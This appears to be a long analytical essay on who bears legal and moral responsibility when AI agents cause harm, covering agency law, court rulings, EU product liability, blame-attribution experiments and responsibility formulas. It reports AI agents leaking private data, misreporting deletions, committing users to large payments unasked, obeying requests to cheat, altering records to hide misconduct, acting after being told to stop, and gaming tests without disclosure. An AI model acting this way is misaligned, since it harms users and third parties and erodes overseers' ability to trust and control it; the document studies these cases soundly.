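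Outsiders sometimes do not know who the principal is, or even that there is one. When an agent makes a contract for a named principal, the contract is normally between the principal and the outsider. Desai and Riedl explain that if the agent hides the principal's name or existence, the agent becomes a party too, because the outsider could judge only whether the agent was likely to pay. The rule also gives agents a reason to disclose whom they represent.

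This rule fails in its purpose when the agent is software, which has no money for the other party to recover and no liability to avoid by being open. If the removal firm made a deal with Ruth Calder, it would be relying on the credit of somebody who does not exist. Nora could still be liable, because a person who signs a contract under an invented name is ordinarily bound by it, but the firm would have to find her. A labelling statute might require the firm to be told that it was dealing with software, but not whose software it was.

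#### Paying for the agent's wrongs

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. If a delivery driver makes a short detour to buy lunch and hits a cyclist, the employer usually has to pay. If he abandons his round and drives to the seaside, he is on what lawyers call a "frolic" of his own, and the employer is not liable. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber who decides how to fix the boiler, is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs.

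Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software. Strictly speaking, it makes one person liable for another's wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so it cannot commit a wrong. Courts also look for personal motives when they decide whether an employee was acting for their own purposes rather than the employer's (on a "frolic"), and software has no such motives.

A less well-known rule, section 7.05 of the Restatement, makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. It fits AI much better because the wrong is the principal's own. The driver would not need to show that the software did anything legally wrong, only that Nora chose or supervised it carelessly and that harm was foreseeable. Kolt recommends a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, though he doubts that the foreseeability requirement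 makes sense for systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

### How courts and legislatures have responded

#### Words that belong to the company

In the best-known cases, courts have treated the software's text as the company's own words, so they have not needed to decide whether software can be an agent.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told Moffatt to book a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. According to another page of the website, customers could not claim it after they had travelled. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

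In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected Air Canada's argument, which it said in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts. The airline's argument would have been odd even if a human employee had given the information, because companies are often liable for what their staff tell customers.

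On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich went further and held Google directly liable for statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements". They had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did. Google had argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources.

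*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) relates the ruling to an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company is not liable for what its customers say because it only transmits their words, while a newspaper is liable for what it prints because it chooses the words. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. The Munich court reached a similar result more directly, since a company needs no agent to be liable for its own statements.

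The reasoning would apply quite naturally to the advice service that Nora ran with an AI agent, because she offered its answers to the public. It less clearly covers the letter she delegated to complain about a table, because Google built its own system and published the results as part of its business, whereas Nora used someone else's system once.

#### Whose visit is it?

Courts have also had to decide who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over software that shops on Amazon for its users. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, Amazon complained that the software entered password-protected areas through customers' accounts and disguised itself as a person browsing. A district court temporarily banned the software, rejecting the argument that an AI agent automatically has its user's permission to be on the site.

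In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to the legal news service Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. It reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

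The court treated the software as the user's way of visiting a shop, which is close to Köhler's instrument view. The ruling helped Perplexity, but its reasoning may hurt users, because a court that treats the visit as the user's could more easily hold the user responsible for damage done during it. So far, the ruling covers only a preliminary question under the hacking laws and does not settle who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing.

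#### Statutes and official statements

Under the U.S. E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if software acting as an "electronic agent" made it without any person reviewing the deal at the time. But the agent's action must be "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind, and Congress left the courts to decide when that is so.

Under California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue about causation, foreseeability and how much others were at fault.

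AB 316 stops Nora from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the driver would still have to establish a claim against her, for instance by proving that she was careless. Nora can also still argue that she could not have foreseen what the AI would do, which was always the better argument. The law therefore leaves room for much of what Matthias had in mind.

Statements from the federal government in 2026 have mostly concerned hacking and security. In a June executive order, the president told the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including by people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. The cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warned that AI agents can make it difficult to trace who is responsible for a decision, and advised organisations to keep logs and give agents no more access than they need. In the autumn, several senators from both parties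 called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### What developers owe under European product liability law

In the European Union, an injured person may be able to claim compensation from the developer without proving that anyone was careless. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revision into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

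The revised directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Proving these could be nearly impossible for complex software, so courts can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. If a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, courts can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

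The manufacturer Matthias describes could argue that the machine learned its dangerous behaviour after leaving the factory. That argument is now much weaker, because courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and manufacturers remain liable for defects in the updates they control.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The child whom Matthias's robot pet ran into could claim under it, but the driver could not, because it does not cover lost reputation or wages on their own. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which matters for people who run home-made AI agents. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Anyone suing a careless operator therefore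 still relies mainly on national law.

### Should agency law apply at all?

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems that arise whenever someone delegates: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, instructions leave gaps, loyalties conflict, and agents pass work on to others. He does not claim that agency law applies directly to AI agents.

When several parties contributed to a harm, Kolt would focus less on who was most at fault than on who could have prevented it and who has the means to repair it. Developers will often be liable under this approach, because they have the test results, can change the design and usually have more money. This seems right for a defect that affects thousands of users, but it works less well when the operator knew something the developer could not, such as that the only van in town belongs to a particular driver.

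He also describes a side effect of the rule that agents with special skills must meet a higher standard. If the law applied this rule to specialised medical or legal AI agents, well-funded companies might prefer to sell only general-purpose ones. Smaller companies with fewer resources would then build the specialised agents, and might build them worse.

Desai and Riedl move further from legal doctrine, treating agency law as a list of harms and asking how engineers could prevent them. A human agent can ignore a spending limit and face the consequences later. Software usually reaches a bank or a shop through an API, an interface that can reject requests, so an engineer can make a forbidden payment impossible. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to their users, which they think computer scientists have neglected. Their approach is a good way to prevent harm,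 but it does not determine who pays if nobody set a spending limit.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a later version of the LitAI paper, argue that agency law does not fit. It assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the software developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. AI agents also fail at the duties that human agents owe:

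- **Loyalty.** In a test of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- **Obedience.** An AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after somebody other than its owner called the request urgent.
- **Disclosure.** An AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but they were still in the session's working memory.

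Human agents break these duties too, and agency law exists partly because they do. The more serious problem is that penalties cannot deter software. A dishonest broker can lose money, a licence and a reputation, but an AI agent has none of these to lose, however good its model is.

Loyalty, obedience and disclosure are duties to the principal, so their failure is a good reason for Nora not to trust her AI agent as she would a solicitor. That failure matters much less to the driver, who was never the agent's principal. He needs the rules that connect an agent's conduct to the person behind it, and Cheong and colleagues agree that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

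*Operational Agency* proposes instead that courts infer the equivalent of a state of mind from how the AI system functions. The goals the system pursues stand in for intent, its predictions stand in for foresight, and its safety features show how much care went into it. A court would then trace these goals, predictions and safety features back to the people who shaped them.

The proposal has a precedent in Roman law. A slave had no legal personality, but a master could give him a fund to trade with. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and liable for others only up to the value of the fund. A similar rule for AI agents would limit Nora's liability to what she had entrusted to the software. This limit could work for bad purchases, where the fund roughly matches the risk. It would do little for the driver, since an AI agent can accuse him of drinking without spending any money.

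### Yao's sorting scheme and the Davos sponsorship

Yao tries to keep ordinary tort law by first classifying the interaction that produced the harm as tool use, joint planning or drifting. In joint planning, the person may either set a goal for the AI system or follow its advice. Three of Nora's letters fit this scheme fairly well.

| What happened | Example | Closest existing rule | Who is likely to be liable |
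|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the person controls each step | The polished letter | Defective products and missing warnings | The person; the developer if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning: the person sets the goal and the AI system chooses the means | The delegated letter | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the person controlled or approved the means |
| Joint planning: the AI system advises and the person acts | The proposed letter | A professional relying on an expert | The person who failed to check; the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
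| Drift: the AI system takes up a goal nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm | An employee's frolic, and strict product liability | The developer |

Yao's main example of people acting on an AI system's advice is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. Lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. Yao thinks professionals must question an AI system's advice as they would a human consultant's. Part of the liability could shift to the developer if the software presented made-up decisions as real without warning.

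To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the interaction log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool uses connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Did the step fall within the system's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the system do something high-risk without asking for confirmation? High-risk steps include those that are irreversible, affect other people or have legal consequences.

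A harmful step belongs under joint planning if it was an unauthorised means to the person's goal, and under drift if the system had replaced that goal with another. A high-risk step creates a duty to ask for confirmation, but its risk alone does not decide the category.

Yao applies the questions to a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least to meet people there, and asked an AI agent to arrange it. Overnight, the agent wrote to people with links to the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. Heyneman woke to find that it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

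The answer to the first two questions is yes, because Heyneman had set a goal and buying a sponsorship is an ordinary, if expensive, way to get into a conference. The third depends on what permissions he had given the agent. The answer to the fourth is also yes, because the agent made a large financial commitment without waking him. Yao therefore classifies the case as joint planning. The agent pursued the right goal in a bad way, and a request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a requirement to ask for approval. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

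That covers who might have to compensate Heyneman, but the organisers wanted the money they had been promised, and their claim depends on whether the agent had authority to commit him. Heyneman had probably given it no actual authority to buy a sponsorship. If it wrote from his account and in his name, though, the businessman could argue that it had apparent authority. Comparing the agent to an independent contractor doesn't answer this argument, because independent contractors, as brokers often are, can also bind their clients to deals.

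### Does the contractor comparison reward carelessness?

Suppose two other people want to go to Davos. One gives an AI agent three pages of instructions about whom to contact, what to say and how to negotiate. The other types "get me into Davos" and doesn't check on the agent again. Both agents then spread a false story about a rival speaker. If the test is who controlled the means, the careful user looks like an employer and may have to pay, while the careless user looks like someone who hired a contractor and may not.

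Kolt anticipated this problem with agency law in general, quoting a warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". That would create the wrong incentive, since people would be safer from lawsuits the less they knew about what their software was doing.

Yao's scheme has some protection against this. The log records the user's choice to turn on an autonomous mode, and a court can count that choice against them. In the MJ Rathbun case, Yao would ask how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. But these safeguards come from negligence law, and the contractor comparison adds nothing to them. They also depend heavily on what the user did knowingly, so somebody who never thought about the risks could be held less responsible than somebody who considered them and went ahead.

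The reason for excusing people who hire contractors does not apply to AI agents either. A plumber has his own skills, duties and usually insurance, and the neighbours can sue him if he floods the flat below, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao puts the developer in the agent's place as the party to sue, which may suit the victim if the developer is a rich company. But if the operator assembled the agent from free software and switched between several models, the victim may have nobody to sue except the operator, who would be excused if the agent were treated as a contractor.

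Drift makes the same problem worse, because Yao holds that it ends the user's vicarious liability. Yet drift can be hard to tell from a badly chosen means, and a great deal of money could depend on which one a court finds. Yao considers the attack on Shambaugh closer to drift, but if the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, the attack was a means to the operator's goal, which counts as joint planning under Yao's second question.

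It would be better to keep the four questions and drop the contractor comparison for operators. The questions help establish what happened and whether anyone had a chance to stop it. Section 7.05 has a more suitable test of the operator's conduct, which is whether they chose, instructed and supervised the agent with reasonable care. Under that test, going to bed after typing four words counts against the careless user. The test is also consistent with a principle that Kolt takes from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

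### Deception and innocent agents

Carelessness is enough for many civil claims, but the main deception offences require a guilty state of mind. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by false representation only if they act dishonestly, know that the representation is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. American wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. Courts cannot convict an AI system, so prosecutors have to prove that a person had the required state of mind.

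Responsibility is not especially difficult to assign when someone uses an AI system to carry out a deception they planned. Criminal law has long held that a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent, someone who does not know they are taking part in it, is the perpetrator and not merely an accomplice.

The English case of *R v Michael* (1840) shows how far the doctrine reaches. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child knew what was in the bottle and the poison did not reach the baby as she had planned.

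*Operational Agency* draws on this doctrine for AI systems. A court may not need it, because software is not a person, and we do not usually describe a gunman as acting through his gun. Under American federal law, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves is punishable as if they had done it. A court applying this rule does not need to decide whether an AI system is an agent, an instrument or something in between.

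The doctrine of innocent agency remains useful when a deception involves both people and software. If Paul Carpenter told the truth about the Biden robocall, he was an innocent agent who used a voice-cloning program without knowing why Steve Kramer wanted the recording. The researchers in Latin America who unknowingly worked for a Russian influence campaign were in a similar position. But the doctrine determines only whose act it was. The New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer even though he admitted that the calls were his.

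It is much harder to convict somebody whose AI agent came up with the deception. The mother in *Michael* intended the baby's death, although it happened in a way she did not expect. Nora intended to get compensation for a table, and she neither wanted nor knew about her AI agent's false accusation that the driver had been drinking. She therefore did not commit fraud, however careless she was.

Inferring intent from how the system functions would not close this gap. The log might show that the agent consistently picked the claim most likely to produce a payment, whether or not it was true. That would be evidence of the agent's goal, but a criminal court has to determine what Nora intended. Convicting her based on the agent's goals would punish her for a state of mind she never had.

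The same log could still contain evidence about Nora herself. If she told the agent to pose as a former customer, the deception was hers, even if the agent wrote every word. Her position would also change if she read the log, saw that the agent had been inventing drunken drivers, and set it to work on her next complaint without changing anything. A jury could then conclude that she knew its claims might be untrue and meant to profit from them.

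## Whom do people blame, and does delegating to AI make them less honest?

Jurors deciding what Nora knew would also have their own views about who is to blame when a person and an AI system do harm together. Psychologists study these views by asking people to judge short invented stories, and the answers depend heavily on who chose the means. Other researchers have used real-money experiments to test whether people cheat more when software does it for them.

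### An AI system hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by Carro and Lagnado, reports five studies with British and American participants. In most of the stories, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome, on scales from 0 to 100. They rated each party separately, so they could raise one party's score without lowering another's.

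In the first study, which had 50 participants, a user named Henry Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it hacked the bank without being told to. Participants rated the AI higher than Brown both as a cause (80 to 42) and for blame (78 to 45). When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intentions and foresight most often, followed by the AI's autonomy and the fact that it had broken a rule.

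The second study varied how much the AI decided. When Brown ordered the hack himself, participants rated him 82 as a cause and the AI 62, although the AI still found the security flaws and moved the money. In earlier research where one person instructed another, participants usually saw the person who carried out the act as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest their participants thought the AI had little freedom to disobey. Only this version of the story called Brown "malicious", and that word alone may have raised his score.

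In another version, the AI chose the goal as well. Brown only mentioned that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would give the AI influence. Participants rated his blame at 49 on average, almost the same as when he had asked for money. That is hard to justify, since he had asked for nothing and had no obvious reason to expect a crime. But the ratings varied widely, with some participants blaming him a great deal and others hardly at all.

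The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The fourth returned to the original roles and added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could help attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Brown asked the AI for money and then went grocery shopping, although users were supposed to monitor the system.

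| Story | Brown: cause / blame | AI: cause / blame | Developer: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | – |
| Brown asks for money; the AI chooses to hack | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | – |
| The AI chooses the goal and the means | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | – |
| The AI orders the hack; Brown carries it out | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | – |
| The AI asks for money; Brown chooses to hack | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | – |
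| Brown orders the hack; the developer ignored its tests | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| Brown asks for money; the developer tested too little | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

Participants blamed the AI far less than a person for following orders. The AI received a blame score of 47 when it hacked the bank on Brown's orders, while Brown received 87 when he hacked it on the AI's orders. Perhaps participants assumed that Brown could easily have refused.

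In the story where Brown asked only for money, adding the developer lowered his blame from 50 to 36 and left the AI's roughly unchanged. This is odd, because in the longer story Brown was also at fault for leaving the AI unsupervised.

The fifth study divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and agent software, which carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants gave the agent software a causal rating of 78, the language model 69 and Brown 25. Brown's rating had been 51 when the story described the AI as a single system, although his actions were the same. Dividing the AI made little difference when he had ordered the hack.

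A lawyer defending Brown would therefore do well to describe the software part by part and emphasize the developer's testing. But the size of these effects is uncertain because Carro and Lagnado compared the new ratings with those from the second study, whose participants were about eight years younger on average. The difference in samples may explain some of the drop.

Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible when the AI chose the means. But Matthias argued that such blame would be unjust, not that people would stop assigning it, and a survey cannot show whether the blame is just. If many people blame Brown for mentioning his campaign, he has reason to worry about a jury, but he may not deserve the blame. The ratings matter to the law mainly because courts often rely on common sense to decide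 which of many contributing factors counts as the cause.

### Why the studies disagree

Earlier experiments found no general tendency to blame AI more or less than people. In the studies that Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed self-driving cars more than the humans involved, and tended to hold the AI more responsible in everyday collaboration. In health care, they judged humans and AI about equally. In a story about farming, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that had made the same decision.

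Some of the disagreement probably comes from asking different questions. An experimenter can ask whether a person or an AI system in the same story deserves more blame, or compare two versions of the story, with a human in one and a machine in the same role in the other. These comparisons gave opposite results in the bank stories. Participants blamed the AI that chose to hack more than the user who had instructed it (74 to 50), but less than they blamed Brown when he made that choice in its place (94).

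People also expect different things of machines than of humans. In one experiment on moral dilemmas, participants blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the choice that would do the most good overall. Expectations may differ between settings too. A self-driving car takes over most of what a driver does, while medical software often only advises a doctor, who makes the final decision. An experiment about one may therefore be a poor guide to the other, even if both are called AI.

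The word "AI" seems to have some effect on whom people blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared AI warning systems for cars with purely mechanical ones. People regarded both as mere tools, but they divided responsibility between the driver and the system only when it used AI. Under Köhler's instrument view, a tool cannot share responsibility, but ordinary people apparently think it can. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) reports that an AI system's involvement can also make its user look less responsible for racial bias.

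The bank stories resemble Nora's delegated letter more than the other settings studied so far, because she set a harmless goal and the AI agent chose harmful means. The stories suggest that a jury might blame the software more than her, and might blame her even less if it heard that the developer had been careless. This shift in blame would not help the driver if the developer could not be held liable.

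### People go easier on themselves

The participants in the bank studies judged a stranger. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked whether people judge themselves by the same standard when an AI system was involved in their actions.

In the first study, participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex had put a Tesla into its "Assertive" driving mode and that the car had hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave themselves an average of −33 and Alex −36, a small difference. They also thought the car had slightly more of a mind when it was their own.

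The second study found a larger difference. Participants imagined that they or someone called Riley had $10 to divide with a stranger and had consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice. Delphi rated keeping $8 and giving away $2 as ethical in some cases and unethical in others. It had actually produced both answers, because a change as slight as capitalising the first word of the question could reverse its answer.

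Participants judged themselves more leniently than Riley only when Delphi had approved of the selfish division, rating themselves −12 and Riley −21. When Delphi had disapproved and the person kept the $8 anyway, they rated themselves −18 and Riley −13.

Dong and Bocian conclude that people hold AI responsible for their own wrongs but not for other people's. The second study did not measure how responsible participants thought Delphi was, so they inferred this from how participants judged themselves and Riley. Participants may instead have assumed that they would have followed the advice in good faith, whereas Riley might have been looking for an excuse. In a third study, people were also somewhat more lenient towards members of their own gender when an AI system had approved a selfish choice, and good faith is a less natural explanation for that. All these wrongs were imaginary, and people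 who have really harmed someone may judge themselves differently.

Credit worked differently from blame. When the $10 was divided equally, participants rated themselves more highly than Riley whether or not the decision agreed with Delphi's advice. Dong and Bocian take this to mean that people share blame with an AI system but keep the credit.

They connect the result with the "credit–blame asymmetry" that the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues described in 2023. That argument was about what people deserve, and it reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Someone who publishes a good text written largely by AI deserves less credit than if they had written it themselves, because it took less skill and effort, but they can still be fully to blame if they carelessly publish a harmful one. If both claims are correct, users tend to take somewhat more credit than they deserve and too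 little blame.

Onlookers may give the software more credit than its users do. In the driving experiment by Longin and colleagues, participants gave the AI system more credit when an accident was avoided than blame when one happened. Some users do share the credit. Andrea Colamedici, for example, was open about the AI's part in Jianwei Xun's book.

### Cheating through a machine

If people can shift blame to software afterwards, they may also use it to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

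The researchers began with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported the numbers and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts real dishonesty such as fare-dodging.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

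| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Chose the number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained the program on honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

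Köbis and colleagues expected people to cheat more when they could do so without spelling out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the program decided what to report. The researchers were surprised that a quarter of the participants who set rules still cheated, even though they had to state every false number explicitly.

The way the researchers counted cheating may exaggerate the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to what the experiment found. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, so the participants were not choosing at random. The findings also held when the researchers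 changed the labels on the dial and when they compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

A second experiment, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, and they cheated about as much as those who had no choice in the first experiment. The researchers had wrongly predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague. Many people cheated when using the dial, but they did not seem to choose it in order to cheat.

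#### Asking in plain language

People now usually instruct AI systems in ordinary sentences, as Nora did when she told her agent to get compensation for the table. In another experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human assistant and an AI system to report the rolls for them. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules. Independent raters judged that 40% did.

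Participants asked for no more cheating from the AI system than from the human. In a later experiment, people played a tax game in which they reported their earnings and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from the machine, intending it to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for the human assistant. The experiments give good evidence that people are less honest when they delegate to a machine than when they act themselves, but only weak evidence that they are less honest when they delegate to a machine than to a human assistant.

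The largest difference was in what happened to the requests. The researchers gave the instructions to other people, who could earn a bonus by following them, and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Both nearly always obeyed requests to be honest. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the two behaved very differently:

| Task | People who obeyed | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
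| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

Three other models also mostly obeyed. Participants might have written more persuasive instructions for the machine, so the researchers swapped the two sets, and the difference remained.

A human assistant who refuses to help with a fraud protects the victim and gives the person who asked a chance to reconsider. An obedient machine does neither, so the person instructing it may be the only one who could stop the fraud. That is a reason to blame them at least as much as if they had asked a human, although the participants in Dong and Bocian's experiments might not judge themselves that way.

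#### Telling the machine not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues then added one of three warnings to the models' instructions: a general statement that dishonesty is unfair, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a prohibition on misreporting. The researchers put each warning either in the standing instructions from the developer or deployer or at the end of the user's message.

The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the warnings, but in the die-roll task the other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the prohibition was in that position. This makes the method hard to rely on, because someone has to write a separate prohibition for each kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

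Changing how people delegate may therefore be more useful. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do, and always giving people the option of doing the task themselves. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan said that people have a moral compass but delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore.

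### Do newer models still obey?

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated them with current models. Other tests suggest that how readily a model complies depends a great deal on what the user asks for.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times in a scenario where a company's chief executive told an AI agent to help cover up crimes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused every time, while the Chinese model GLM 4.7 never refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had obeyed 98% of the requests to lie about die rolls, perhaps because a false die roll was not serious enough to trigger a refusal.

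*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary office work. A fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 out of its funds asked an AI agent to write to the investors and tidy up the accounts. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often the agent altered company records in a way that could hide evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

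These figures are not a fair ranking, because the researchers, some of them from Anthropic, were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models. The same model could also behave very differently between runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the accounts but refused to rewrite board meeting minutes. In another, it warned the investors from Marcus's laptop after he had told it to stop.

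If models differ this much, an operator may be to blame for choosing an obedient one, as an employer may be for hiring a known swindler. Some people would make that choice deliberately. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who saw several agents' past reports preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

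An AI agent may cheat even when its operator wants honest work. *CheatBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents cheat on their own initiative. On matched tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents also cheated much less often on a chess task when one sentence was changed so that it no longer asked them to beat the best chess programs.

This weakens the excuse that the operator only set the goal, at least for operators who know that a demanding goal can lead an agent to cheat. But they may not find out when an agent has cheated. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. The models cheated in 264 attempts and clearly told the user about the contradiction in only 72 of those. An operator who read only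 the agent's final report would usually have missed the contradiction.

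## Can each party's share of responsibility be calculated?

The participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* rated blame by intuition. Several computer scientists and engineers have proposed formulas instead. A formula gives the same result to everyone who accepts its inputs, which might help a court divide a loss between an operator and a developer. But the formulas give different results for the same case, partly because they measure different things.

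### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped to cause the victory. They therefore count a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it had some of the other votes been different. The more votes we have to change to reach that point, the lower the score:

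degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given factor. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each winning vote scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other supporters would have to switch first, so each vote scores 1/6. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

Suppose Nora's AI agent drafts a blog post falsely claiming that the driver had been drinking, and she lets it be published without checking it. There would have been no harm if the agent had left the claim out, or if Nora had checked the post and deleted the claim. Either change would have been enough on its own, so the agent's draft and Nora's failure to check each score 1. The scores add up to 2 because they are not shares of a fixed total.

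Now suppose Nora and her friend Sam both approve the post, and the software needs only one approval to release it. If Nora had refused, Sam's approval would still have released the post. Sam's decision has to change before hers matters, so k is 1 and her approval scores 1/2. His scores the same. If the software had needed both approvals, each would have scored 1.

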